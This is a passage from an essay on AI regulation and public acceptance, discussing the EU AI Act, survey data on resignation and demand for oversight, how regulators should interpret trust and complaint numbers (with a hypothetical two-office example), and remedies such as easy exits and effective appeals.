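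Both readings can be right, since the Act could in principle create warranted second-hand trust but fail to do so if nobody checks the developers' own assessments. The final law kept the aim of promoting "human-centric and trustworthy" AI, as *Beyond Trustworthy AI* notes. It also added a right to complain to a national authority, which answers part of the criticism. Laux and colleagues insist, however, that people must use such powers, because being able to hold a developer to account does not by itself justify trusting it. One of their remedies, according to The Regulatory Review's *Is the Artificial Intelligence Act Trustworthy?* (2023), is to put laypeople on the boards that assess AI's risks.

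Lay members would help with Beetham's second test, because they could say when a risk that experts accept conflicts with the public's values. They would be less useful for finding technical faults, and a few of them on a large board could end up approving decisions without influencing them.

### Whether resigned people want oversight, and expect it to work

Oversight needs a public that wants it. In 2022, 79% of American adults called regulation urgent, including most of those who were resigned, so people can evidently give up on managing their own settings and still want regulation.

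American polls from 2026 suggest that people still want limits on AI, though the questions were about specific uses. In YouGov's June poll, more people supported than opposed a ban on police use of facial recognition. In a Pew survey the same month, most adults said they wanted more say over AI in their health care. These results can't show whether demand for general regulation has grown since 2022.

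Expectations are much lower. Most Democrats and most Republicans told Pew in 2026 that they had little or no confidence in the government to regulate AI. A person who wants rules but doubts that the government can make them work is much like the resigned shopper, except that she has given up on anybody else controlling her data as well as on controlling it herself.

Low confidence in a regulator can be well founded, but it can also come from party loyalty. Since 2024, confidence has risen among one party's supporters and fallen among the other's. Real changes in policy may partly explain this, but people whose opinion of a regulator depends on who is president are probably not judging its work.

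A survey could measure resignation about oversight by adapting the Annenberg researchers' two statements: "I want an independent body that can stop harmful AI systems" and "I have come to believe that no such body will be able to." Someone who agrees with both needs different evidence from someone who fears the technology itself. A list of systems that a regulator has stopped would directly address their doubt about oversight, but a campaign about the benefits of AI would not.

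### What a regulator may infer from use, trust and complaints

Regulators see how many people use an AI system before they see what those people think of it. High use can mean that people find the system useful, that they are required to use it, or that it is hard to avoid. To tell which, a regulator should find out how many users could easily stop and how much use falls when the system gets worse.

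High trust in an AI system is encouraging only if it rises and falls with the system's performance. When a survey finds high trust, the regulator should compare it with the measured error rate, ask people what they base it on, and repeat the survey after the system is updated. Trust that stays level while errors double is a warning that users are not acting as a check on the system.

Low complaint numbers are the most misleading evidence of public acceptance, because people complain only if a system wrongs them, they notice, and they think complaining will help. In a hypothetical example, two welfare offices each use a score to decide 10,000 claims.

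| | Office A | Office B |
|---|---|---|
| Claimants wrongly refused | 100 | 400 |
| Of these, notice the mistake | 80 | 200 |
| Of these, think a complaint could work and make one | 40 | 20 |
| Complaints per 100 wrong refusals | 40 | 5 |

Office B makes four times as many mistakes as Office A but receives half as many complaints, so a regulator who investigated the office with the most complaints would choose the wrong one. If the regulator checked 500 randomly chosen decisions from each office by hand, it should find about 5 wrong refusals in Office A and 20 in Office B. It could then divide each office's complaints by its estimated errors. A very low ratio would suggest that people either do not know about the mistakes or do not think it worth objecting.

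Automation may lower the ratio further. Laux and colleagues cite research in which people were less outraged by discrimination from an algorithm than by the same discrimination from a person. So if complaints fall after an office replaces officials with software, the decisions may have become fairer, or they may be just as unfair but with no obvious person to blame.

### Remedies for each state

The right remedy depends on why people accept a system, and a remedy that suits one group may be useless to another.

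| Why people accept the system | What would help | What would not |
|---|---|---|
| Warranted trust | Error rates for each task, updated whenever the system changes | A one-time certificate |
| Unwarranted trust | Warnings and corrections at the moment of use | A reassuring human supervisor with no power |
| Approval without knowledge | Telling people when a system has judged them | A general campaign about AI |
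| Resignation | An easy exit, or an appeal that can reverse the decision | More information alone |
| Adapted preference | A period with the system switched off, after which people choose | Asking whether they are satisfied |

People who trust an AI system need evidence to keep their trust in line with its performance. The correct answers served this purpose in the experiment with reliable and unreliable assistants. Published error rates can partly do the same, if they cover the tasks people actually use the system for.

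Giving resigned people evidence without the power to act on it may make matters worse, as it seems to have done for the Chinese smartphone users. Many privacy laws give people the right to see, correct, move or delete their data, but to use it a person must know the right exists, find the form and expect the company to comply. In 2022, 73% of American adults said they did not have time to keep up with ways to control what companies know about them. Turow and colleagues conclude that such laws require knowledge and confidence that people lack.

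An exit therefore has to place almost no burden on the people who use it. Where people can do without a system, the simplest exit is a default under which the assistant stores no conversations and the car sends no footage unless the owner asks for it. The claims clerk's employer requires her to use the tool, so her exit might be a union-negotiated agreement that lets staff work without the assistant when they judge it would do the job badly.

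People can't opt out of police cameras or fraud scores, so they have to be able to appeal instead. A useful appeal goes to a person who can overturn the result, suspends the penalty until the appeal is decided, and requires the agency to prove that the score was right. Agencies should also publish how many appeals succeed. A success rate of one third, for example, would give people who thought appealing was pointless a reason to try. If appeals almost never succeed, the regulator should check a random sample of the rejected ones before concluding that the score is accurate.
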